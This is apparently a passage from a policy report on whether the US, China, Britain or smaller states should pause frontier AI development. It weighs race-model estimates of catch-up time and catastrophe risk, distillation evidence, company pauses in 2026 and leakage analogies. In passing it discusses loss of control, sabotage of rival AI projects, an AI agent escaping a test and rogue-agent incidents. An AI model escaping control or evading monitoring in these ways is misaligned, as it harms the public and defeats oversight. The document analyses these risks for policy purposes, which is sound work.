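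In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this argument. Gan assumes that a follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its progress each month, and that diffusion, or copying from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. The follower therefore gains more from copying when the leader is further ahead.

If the gap is G and the follower is keeping pace, it is G/(a + δG) months behind, which Gan calls the raw lead. When the leader halts, the follower draws level after

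T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. This quotient is 1 if the follower copies nothing, and it rises as copying becomes more important.

For example, if the leader is six months ahead and the gap is set at 100 points, a follower that keeps pace must gain about 16.7 points a month. If u is 3.9, about 13.3 of those points come from copying and 3.4 from its own research. The table shows what the formula implies for these values after a halt.

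| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Monthly gain from copying | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

After six months, this follower still has almost a third of the gap to close, whereas one that had kept its speed would have caught up. It needs another six months to catch up, so a leader with a six-month lead can pause for about a year.

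The estimate of roughly twelve months to catch up comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also proposed a lead of four to eight months. Gan calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from copying to match these estimates. The share is about 80% in the simple formula and 81% in a fuller version where research accelerates as models improve. It would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Because Gan derived the 81% from the twelve-month estimate, it isn't evidence for that estimate.

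The follower that these numbers imply is also probably weaker than China. At the same capability, it does research at 13% of the leader's full speed, which in the model corresponds to having 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a seventh would give about 38% of the leader's speed. Gan also tried followers with 27% and 42% of the leader's speed, which caught up in 9.1 and 7.6 months, so China would need about eight months instead of twelve. National totals are a crude guide to what one laboratory can use, but a difference of about four months would matter to anyone planning a year's pause.

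A leader that slows down instead of halting can keep first place much longer. In the model, a follower that catches up has nothing left to copy, so it can't overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With Gan's numbers, the leader would stay ahead while using less than 1% of its computing power to make models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. But it would have almost no margin by the end, so any error in the estimate could put it behind.

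### How much Chinese developers copy

Estimates of China's lag fit Gan's starting point fairly well. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models were on average seven months behind the American frontier after 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. But Chinese developers could keep a steady lag either by copying a great deal or by doing equally fast research of their own. Only a halt would show which they are doing, and no leading state has tried one.

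The best evidence of copying comes from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that within a day of a new Claude release, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. Anthropic was campaigning for tighter limits on China at the time, and outsiders can't check its figures. If they are roughly right, Chinese companies copy new American models almost as soon as they are available. They could continue for a while during a ban on training, since the existing models would stay on sale.

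DeepSeek's R1 is evidence for the opposite view. OpenAI hid its o1 model's reasoning from users and published little about how the model was trained, yet DeepSeek matched the approach in four months. Knowing that the approach worked must have helped, but DeepSeek's researchers evidently did much of the work themselves.

Stealing an AI model's weights, the parameters it learns in training, would close the gap at once, which would break the assumptions of the race model. There is no public evidence that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of Chinese firms. A pause would make weights a more attractive target, because the best American model would remain the best for months, but it would also give companies time to protect them.

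Chinese companies publish many of their weights and methods, so they could keep learning from one another if American developers paused. Gan's model leaves this out because it has only one follower.

Copying clearly matters, but a share of 80% looks high for companies as capable as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If the lead is six months, catching up in six to twelve months seems more plausible than either extreme.

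### What a pause would do to the risk

Gan also estimates how a pause would change the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control. The scenario runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Some of the danger comes from using a powerful model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers at every later stage.

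If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing into safety, the chance falls to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. Pausing alone works almost as well because the leader's own systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points, and it can reduce that danger without the follower's help. The follower catches up just as the pause ends, but by then the leader has four times as many chips and pulls ahead again. The main benefit of a joint pause is that it could last longer.

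These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by stopping the other's programme. If both programmes are completed instead, the chance of catastrophe is 99% when both countries race and 94% when the leader pauses alone. The pause makes the leader's own system much safer, but the follower still builds a dangerous one.

| The leader's policy while the follower races | If the first to finish ends the danger | If both programmes finish |
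|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing sold to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of computing on capability, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Researchers must use older models | 87% | 97% |

As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a safe win protects nobody if the loser can carry on. It would then help if the follower used the leader's safety research. When the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the 94% falls to 47%. A country that paused alone would therefore have good reason to publish its findings, at least where they didn't also help its rival build stronger models.

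All of these percentages are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe if a single developer races with no rival come from the AI Futures Project. Gan set the value of safety research so that a simpler one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, but the 40% was the project's guess for a quite different policy. Under the resulting formulas, moving the leader's research computing into safety for a year removes nearly 90% of the later danger at any given level of capability. Someone who doubts that researchers could learn so much in a year would expect a much smaller benefit. The result appears to depend heavily on this assumption, since the risk in the table is still 71% after a pause in which the leader only serves more customers.

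Gan's results also give some support to Shulman's point about timing. If the leader would need 18 months at full speed, the best time to pause is at the start. If it would need 36 months, its best pause begins almost 15 months in, and the risk falls from 87% to 49%.

Gan's model doesn't capture the objection that a follower might race harder once it saw a chance to win, because Gan fixes the follower's behaviour in advance. The follower neither speeds up when the leader stops nor slows down out of relief. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states choose, but only once, so neither model shows how a government would respond if it saw its rival pause.

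### Speed limits that make things worse

Two of the policies in the table leave the world in more danger than a race does, although each makes the leader's own systems safer. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows development just enough to keep the estimated danger below a limit. The other requires researchers to work with models some months old. If the calculation leaves out the follower, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. With the follower racing, the global chance rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the rule about older models.

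Both policies slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable and each month carries the most risk. The follower uses the delay to build equally powerful systems with less safety research behind them, so the world has two very dangerous programmes instead of one. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of the risk in the race and 47 under the ceiling.

A fixed limit on research computing does better because it spreads the delay over the whole period, but too strict a limit raises the risk. With 25% of computing devoted to safety, the risk is 41% if the leader uses 5% for capability research and 67% if it uses only 0.85%. The slower leader poses little danger itself, but it takes nearly four years to finish, and its rival is dangerous for much of that time.

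This result should worry supporters of rules that apply only once models reach a dangerous level, as most proposals do. The problem is smaller if the government also slows the follower. In the model, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and a pause of the new maximum length leaves a risk of 18% instead of 29%. Gan doesn't estimate what slowing the copying would cost or whether anyone could do it.

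### Companies that paused in 2026

No leading state has paused, but two leading companies have, and their rivals' reactions are a small test of how a pause affects the race. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it improved their safety and security, a decision it says came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month.

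On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. He said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

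The delay is only partial because smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. In Gan's model, this shift would be the valuable part of the pause, since a pause without extra safety work achieves little.

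A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published a statement citing its own September pause, but it did not promise a new one. No other frontier developer appears to have announced a matching delay in the first few days. In September, rivals had quickly copied a less demanding measure. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back what they had developed.

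Even the promise about evaluators has been hard to keep in full. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says the evaluators don't get everything an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company loses by pausing. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but the two companies had probably begun work on them long before OpenAI paused. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them.

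Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei describes. The United States wouldn't have lost that much of its lead, because Google and OpenAI kept working. A national pause would stop all the companies at once, so one company's delay isn't much evidence of what the country would give up. It is better evidence of whether restraint spreads. According to Amodei, it spreads because new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. Governments don't compete for staff in this way, so a Chinese official would need some other reason to follow an American pause.

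### What Amodei and Altman ask of governments

Neither man asks for a unilateral pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants a slower pace. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

His September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to prevent theft and unauthorised distillation of American models, according to The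 Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Gan's terms, chip controls slow the follower's own research and the other measures slow diffusion, so together they would give America more time to be careful.

In the November essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed auditors, and give evaluators access. The law would also restrict AI systems that build their own successors without human involvement, and it would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei wants U.S. states to remain free to pass stricter rules.

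One of Amodei's proposals closely resembles a rule in Gan's model that requires researchers to use older models, which raised the global risk from 80% to 87%. UA.News reports that, under the proposal, a company couldn't use a much more powerful new model to help build the next one for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version. Gan didn't test Amodei's version, and a delay of two or three months with tighter chip controls might not let China catch up. But Congress should want to know whether the rule would raise the risk before writing it into law.

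Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if what matters is whether Chinese companies would push far beyond the American frontier after reaching it. That distinction matters in Gan's model, where a follower that has drawn level slows to its own research speed. Even if the follower overtook the United States during a three-year American halt, the United States would still finish first. This result depends heavily on the follower's weak research, which is the least convincing part of the calibration. A rival might also do serious harm with a temporary lead.

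Altman asks much less of government in his reply. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and OpenAI would begin by asking whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This is a good argument for a law, but UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't say what role the state would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

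Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. China's suspicion is understandable, since the essay proposed tighter chip controls as well as cooperation. Those controls make an American slowdown safer for America, but they also make it harder for China to see the slowdown as restraint.

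### Whether China could bring about a pause alone

China is also a leading state, and it could pause first. That would remove the most common American argument for racing, but American companies such as Google and OpenAI would still compete with each other. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on risk again depends on whether the winner can stop the loser. In Gan's model, if the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, removing the Chinese programme lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 80% to 75%, the figure for an American developer racing without a rival. If both programmes would otherwise run to completion, removing China's lowers it from 99% to 75%. In that case, China's restraint would reduce the risk considerably more than a one-year American pause, although this compares a permanent stop with a temporary one.

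China might also try to force the United States to stop. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs. In October 2025 it announced export rules that could have reached advanced chips made abroad, then suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping. Cutting off rare earths would slow chip production, but American companies could keep training on the chips they have. A blockade of Taiwan would disrupt the chip supply much more and might start a war. It would also hurt China, which depends on Taiwanese chips for many other products.

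Sabotage would be more direct. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could disable a rival's AI project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres, and that the threat might deter a bid for dominance. A cyberattack could interrupt a training run for days or weeks. Stopping American development for a year would probably take repeated attacks on many sites, and the United States would have strong reasons to retaliate and to move its research to better-protected places. China could probably delay American AI development by force, but could not safely stop it without Washington's agreement.

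## If a state outside the lead paused alone

A pause by Canada or Britain would affect the race far less than a pause by China, but some campaigners want such countries to pause anyway. PauseAI (2024), an international campaign group, proposes to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It writes that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now". It thinks a pause matters most in the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are, and it doesn't expect any country to hold back for long if others continue. Some supporters also argue that it's wrong for a state to contribute to a danger of this size, whatever other states do.

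People usually argue that a pause by a state outside the lead wouldn't affect the leading states, which set the pace. The British government said something similar in September 2026, when peers proposed a "kill switch", an emergency power to shut down AI systems. A government spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Even people who want a worldwide halt accept much of this. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council, because no agreement would work without them.

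The moral argument doesn't depend on the pause changing anything abroad. But a government that wants to slow the race needs some idea of how much its own pause would slow it.

### How much the frontier would slow

Frontier progress depends on researchers, money and computing power, so a country that supplies little of these has little to withdraw. Some of the work it forbids will also continue in other countries, an effect climate economists call leakage. Even where inputs do fall, progress falls by a smaller proportion, because a laboratory that loses some of its chips can drop its least promising experiments first.

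Suppose a state supplies a share m of the world's inputs to frontier AI, a fraction L of those inputs moves abroad, and the speed of progress grows as inputs raised to the power β. Work that would have taken T months then takes

T/(1 − m(1 − L))^β months.

In a purely illustrative example, a state supplies 5% of the world's inputs and half of them move abroad when it pauses, so the world loses 2.5%. If progress grows as the square root of inputs, as research speed does with computing power in Gan's model, it slows by about 1.3%. A path of 18 months, the length of Gan's scenario, would then take about 18.2 months, so the pause would delay the frontier by roughly a week.

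| Share of world inputs | Share that moves abroad | How progress grows with inputs | Delay to an 18-month path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half | Square root | 1 week |
| 5% | None | Square root | 2 weeks |
| 5% | Half | In proportion | 2 weeks |
| 5% | None | In proportion | 4 weeks |
| 18% | None | Square root | 1.9 months |
| 72% | Half | Square root | 4.5 months |

Preventing all leakage doubles the delay, as does assuming that progress is proportional to inputs, but the two together still produce a delay of only about a month. The delay would be large only if the state had a much bigger share of inputs. The last row uses the American share of AI computing power, although it leaves out China's ability to catch up. The 18% row uses the combined share of all countries outside the two leading states, so even if they all paused and nothing leaked, the delay would be less than two months.

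For most countries, 5% is too high. The calculation also treats the world's developers as a single laboratory, but the speed of the frontier depends on the leading developer. If the pause took researchers and chips from a company in eighth place, the frontier might not slow at all.

The formula could also be too pessimistic. It assumes that developers can make up for one lost input with a little more of another, which is wrong for a chokepoint such as Taiwan's chip production. A discovery can be hard to replace too. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed in their Chinchilla work that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of training text, and other companies changed their methods as a result. If a ban had prevented that work and nobody else had noticed the mistake for a year, the ban would have delayed the field by much more than a week. But OpenAI had already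 published research on the same question, so another team would probably have found the answer in less than a year.

### How much would move abroad

The assumption that half the work would leak is also a guess. Climate policy has the largest body of evidence on leakage, and the estimates vary widely. Branger and Quirion (2014) collected 25 studies, mostly economic simulations, and found that leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. At that average, for every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide that a group of countries cuts at home, other countries emit about 14 tonnes more.

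Studies of actual outcomes disagree even more. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Aichele and Felbermayr compared countries with and without binding targets under the Kyoto climate treaty. The targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7%, but the emissions caused by what people consumed didn't fall, because imports made up the difference. This would mean that nearly all of the reduction leaked abroad. But Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. That may be because European companies received many of their permits free, and because cement is expensive to ship. A ban on training AI models might leak more, since it would be much harsher than a modest carbon price and a model's weights cost almost nothing to send abroad.

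Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison for computing work. In the spring of 2021 China, then the largest mining country, began shutting the industry down. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the American share of the world's mining power rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. The network's total power fell by about half but had recovered by December. Some of the recovery took place in China, where the centre's data suggest that miners continued in secret. The remaining miners earn more when others stop, which encourages this kind of recovery. Something similar would happen with AI chips, because they are scarce and someone else would buy the ones that British companies no longer wanted.

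Researchers move abroad less easily than machines do. In August 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimate that American research in the field fell 35% to 40% below its expected level, mostly in the first two years. It then recovered, partly because American researchers worked with partners abroad. Privately funded work remained legal, so a ban might have had a larger effect. If the path to very powerful AI took 18 months, a two-year disruption would cover all of it, so how slowly research moves abroad may matter more to a pause than how much eventually moves.

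Nearly all the computing and the money that pays for it would therefore probably move, but perhaps only some of the people would move in time. Half is a reasonable guess for the share that would move from a country that mainly contributes researchers, but it is probably too low for a Gulf state that mostly hosts data centres.

### What fewer competitors would do

A pause might also reduce the danger by leaving fewer competitors, even if it hardly slowed those that remained. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the model in which a leader takes only about as much care as its lead allows, also covers how the number of teams affects the danger. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. It succeeds with probability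 s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures enmity, so if e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and replacing a rival's win with its own is worth se. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With more rivals, a team is less likely to have won anyway, so the expected loss from cutting safety shrinks while the expected gain stays the same.

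In the table, µ and e are both 1. The table also covers the case in which every team knows all teams' capabilities, where the chance of disaster for these values is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

| Number of teams | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

If no team knows how capable any team is, one team's withdrawal lowers the chance of disaster most when few teams are competing. The chance falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams withdraws, but from 50% to zero if one of two does, because a team without rivals gains nothing by hurrying.

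But a pause affects the danger only if the state that pauses is a competitor. All the teams in the model start with the same chance of winning, and no Canadian developer has anything close to that chance. A Canadian ban would therefore leave the number of teams and the danger unchanged.

Even a developer that is trying to compete may be too far behind to affect the leaders. In the model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Removing the eighth-place team doesn't change that lead. If France closed Mistral, which is far behind the frontier, the leading American companies would be under the same pressure as before.

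More competitors can make this race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues find this reversal only when capability matters much more than risk-taking, so it isn't a good reason to encourage more companies to join, but it does show that removing a competitor isn't always helpful.

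### Britain and Google DeepMind

Britain is the hardest case for the view that only the leading states matter. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so can influence how companies deploy models but not how they create them. Britain fits this definition poorly because Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London.

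Parliament already has a bill that would ban superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government said the bill was not the right approach. It is unlikely to get much further, since bills from individual members rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

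A version of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from before the bill's introduction defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by displacing or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A ban on such AI alone would barely affect DeepMind today.

But the draft bill also covers steps toward superintelligence. It would criminalize intentional work on AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction. It would also restrict work that materially improves a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, obtain money or develop dangerous technology. If a developer's work had produced such an improvement, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence and could convict the developer if they had unreasonably ignored that risk. Models that write better software also tend to be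 better at hacking, so these rules could easily cover the next version of Gemini. The bill would therefore come close to a full pause for DeepMind.

Individuals who broke the ban could face life imprisonment, and companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so a fine based on the whole group's turnover could exceed $40 billion. Courts would also generally have to order the models involved to be destroyed. Because the offences cover what people do, a researcher in London could probably commit one while using chips in Iowa, so the ban could affect much more frontier work than Britain's small share of computing power suggests.

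Google could respond by moving the work. It could withdraw British access to the code and model weights within days and give projects to colleagues in California or Zurich within weeks. Moving researchers would take longer. The American L-1 visa lets a company transfer managers and specialists who have worked for it abroad for at least a year, and it has no annual limit. Many senior researchers could be in California within a few months if the American government cooperated. Others would stay for their families or because they like London. DeepMind has reportedly used non-compete clauses of up to a year for some British staff, which would delay a move to OpenAI but wouldn't stop Google from transferring them. A bill takes months to pass, so Google could do much of this before the ban began.

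Suppose, again only for illustration, that London supplies 30% of Google's research inputs and half of that moves abroad. Under the same square-root rule, Google would take about 19.5 months instead of 18. The six-week delay would hurt Google, but Anthropic and OpenAI would carry on as before. If either was level with Google, the frontier would hardly slow.

The pressure on the leader also wouldn't fall by much. If Google had dropped out in November, Anthropic's lead over the next company on the Artificial Analysis index would have grown from 6 points to 8. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the larger lead would let Anthropic take a little more care.

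A British ban could weaken Google DeepMind relative to rivals that may be less willing to stop. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, according to speakers in a Lords debate published by Westminster Brief. A ban in Britain alone wouldn't meet that condition.

The American government has much more power over American developers than the British government has over DeepMind. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Even so, Anthropic noted that rival systems already reproduced the vulnerability behind the order. DeepMind could escape a British order more easily,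 because its parent company and most of the chips are abroad.

### Costs and benefits at home

A country where nobody trains frontier models would lose little at first by banning such training. Its main loss would be the chance to attract a frontier developer later. Britain has more to lose, though less than the size of its AI industry suggests. A government study put the whole AI sector's contribution to the economy at £11.8 billion in 2024, about 0.4% of national output, and most companies in the sector don't train frontier models. Lord Hunt, who wants Britain to lead efforts toward an international moratorium, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that targeted rules for the most powerful models needn't sacrifice growth, and he is probably right about the direct cost.

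The larger economic risk is losing investment that the ban would still allow. In September 2025 American technology companies pledged £31 billion to Britain, much of it for data centres. A company might build elsewhere if it expected further restrictions. Under ControlAI's draft, large providers of computing power would also have to record who used it, how much they used and, where known, for what purpose. These records would help a regulator find a forbidden training run, but some customers would prefer a country that didn't require them.

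Britain could also lose influence over the leading developers. A company whose British staff faced prosecution might stop giving its models to the AI Security Institute. But the institute's access is already insecure. LBC, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and gave it only to vetted American organisations, even though Britain had no ban at the time. Rejecting a ban might therefore not preserve the institute's access.

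A pause on AI would protect a country's own people less than closing a dangerous factory or reactor would. If a reactor fails, the people nearby are in the most danger, but an AI agent that escapes from a test in London can attack a computer in Ohio as easily as one in Leeds. A British ban would prevent some accidents that would have begun in Britain, unless the same work caused them elsewhere. Britain would also have fewer valuable model weights for spies to steal, and less reason to fear attack if rival states began to sabotage one another's AI projects.

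British people would still be exposed to AI from abroad. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken some services offline the week before. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the authorities had not yet identified the attackers. A ban on training in Britain would not have stopped them from using a foreign model. Better defences might have stopped the attack, and Britain can improve them without a pause.

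Even a week's delay might be worth these costs if the danger is as great as campaigners think. If a one-year pause cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's guess for a different policy, and each week reduced the risk equally, one week would reduce it by about 0.7 percentage points. In a population of 69 million, that would save more than 450,000 lives in expectation, which would outweigh any plausible loss of growth.

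But this calculation assumes that developers would use the extra week to make their systems safer. If a pause only takes away some of their researchers and chips, they would reach the same point a week later without doing any more safety work. They might even do less, because some of DeepMind's safety researchers work in London too. Governments and outside researchers would gain a week to prepare, which is worth something but probably far less than the calculation implies. Britain would probably reduce the danger more by paying its remaining AI researchers to work on safety than by keeping them from their old jobs.

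## Other means open to a wealthy state outside the lead

A country's ban on AI work applies only within its borders, but people anywhere can use the results of its safety research. If a British grant produced a reliable test for deception in AI models, Google and Moonshot AI could both use it, and one company's use wouldn't limit the other's. Economists call this a public good. Each country gets only part of the benefit from the public goods it pays for and would rather let others pay, so countries together usually spend too little on them.

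A rich country could benefit from funding safety research even if no other country contributed. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million when they assess road schemes. By that standard, £120 million of safety research would be worth its cost to Britain if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country by about one in a million. Nobody can prove that a grant would achieve even this. But the required effect is so small that Britain would have little reason to refuse just because other countries would benefit too.

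Getting the leading developers to use the research is harder. They readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They were partly motivated by safety, but the method also helped turn language models into useful chatbots, and all the large developers came to use some version of it. The method probably also intensified the race, because the chatbots sold so well. A method that makes a model slower or less capable is less likely to be adopted, and a foreign government can't require developers to use it.

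There is also a political objection. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that no middle power wants to pay for technology that lets American AI development speed ahead. He is writing about defensive technology, but a treasury could object to funding alignment research for the same reason. If British research removed a danger that would otherwise have made Google hesitate, Google would get a free improvement and a reason to go faster.

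### What governments fund now

Britain's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on alignment. At its launch in July 2025, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. At $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, the full £5 million in credits would rent about 300 chips for a year, which is enough for serious experiments but far too few to train a frontier model.

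By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant is therefore about £450,000. The Canadian and Australian safety institutes contribute, as do charities and several AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It says its money does not influence which projects the fund selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

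The projects differ in how easily a developer could adopt their results. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict. They will also test whether the method speeds up training. If it does, companies will want it for that reason alone. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language people can read. LawZero trains the checker to act on its own as little as possible. A company that sells agents would find this harder to adopt, since its customers are paying for systems that act on their own.

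The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their results. The institute announced a second round for the summer, but according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, it later closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers deciding whether to leave a well-paid job in AI development would want more certainty about future funding.

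In October the Chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget Bytes*, from the trade body techUK, puts the package's total for AI security at more than £415 million. Most of this pays for defence against people who misuse AI, including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for a "cyber shield" and a centre to find weaknesses in computer networks. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also reports £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. This spending is sensible for a country that can't control the models, but it wouldn't make the models more likely to follow instructions.

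Britain also funds research on mathematically proving that an AI system meets a specification, as described in *Funded projects* from ARIA, its government agency for high-risk research. A proof would be much stronger evidence than a test, because a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. Outside a narrow task, however, it is difficult to write a specification that captures what people mean by "safe".

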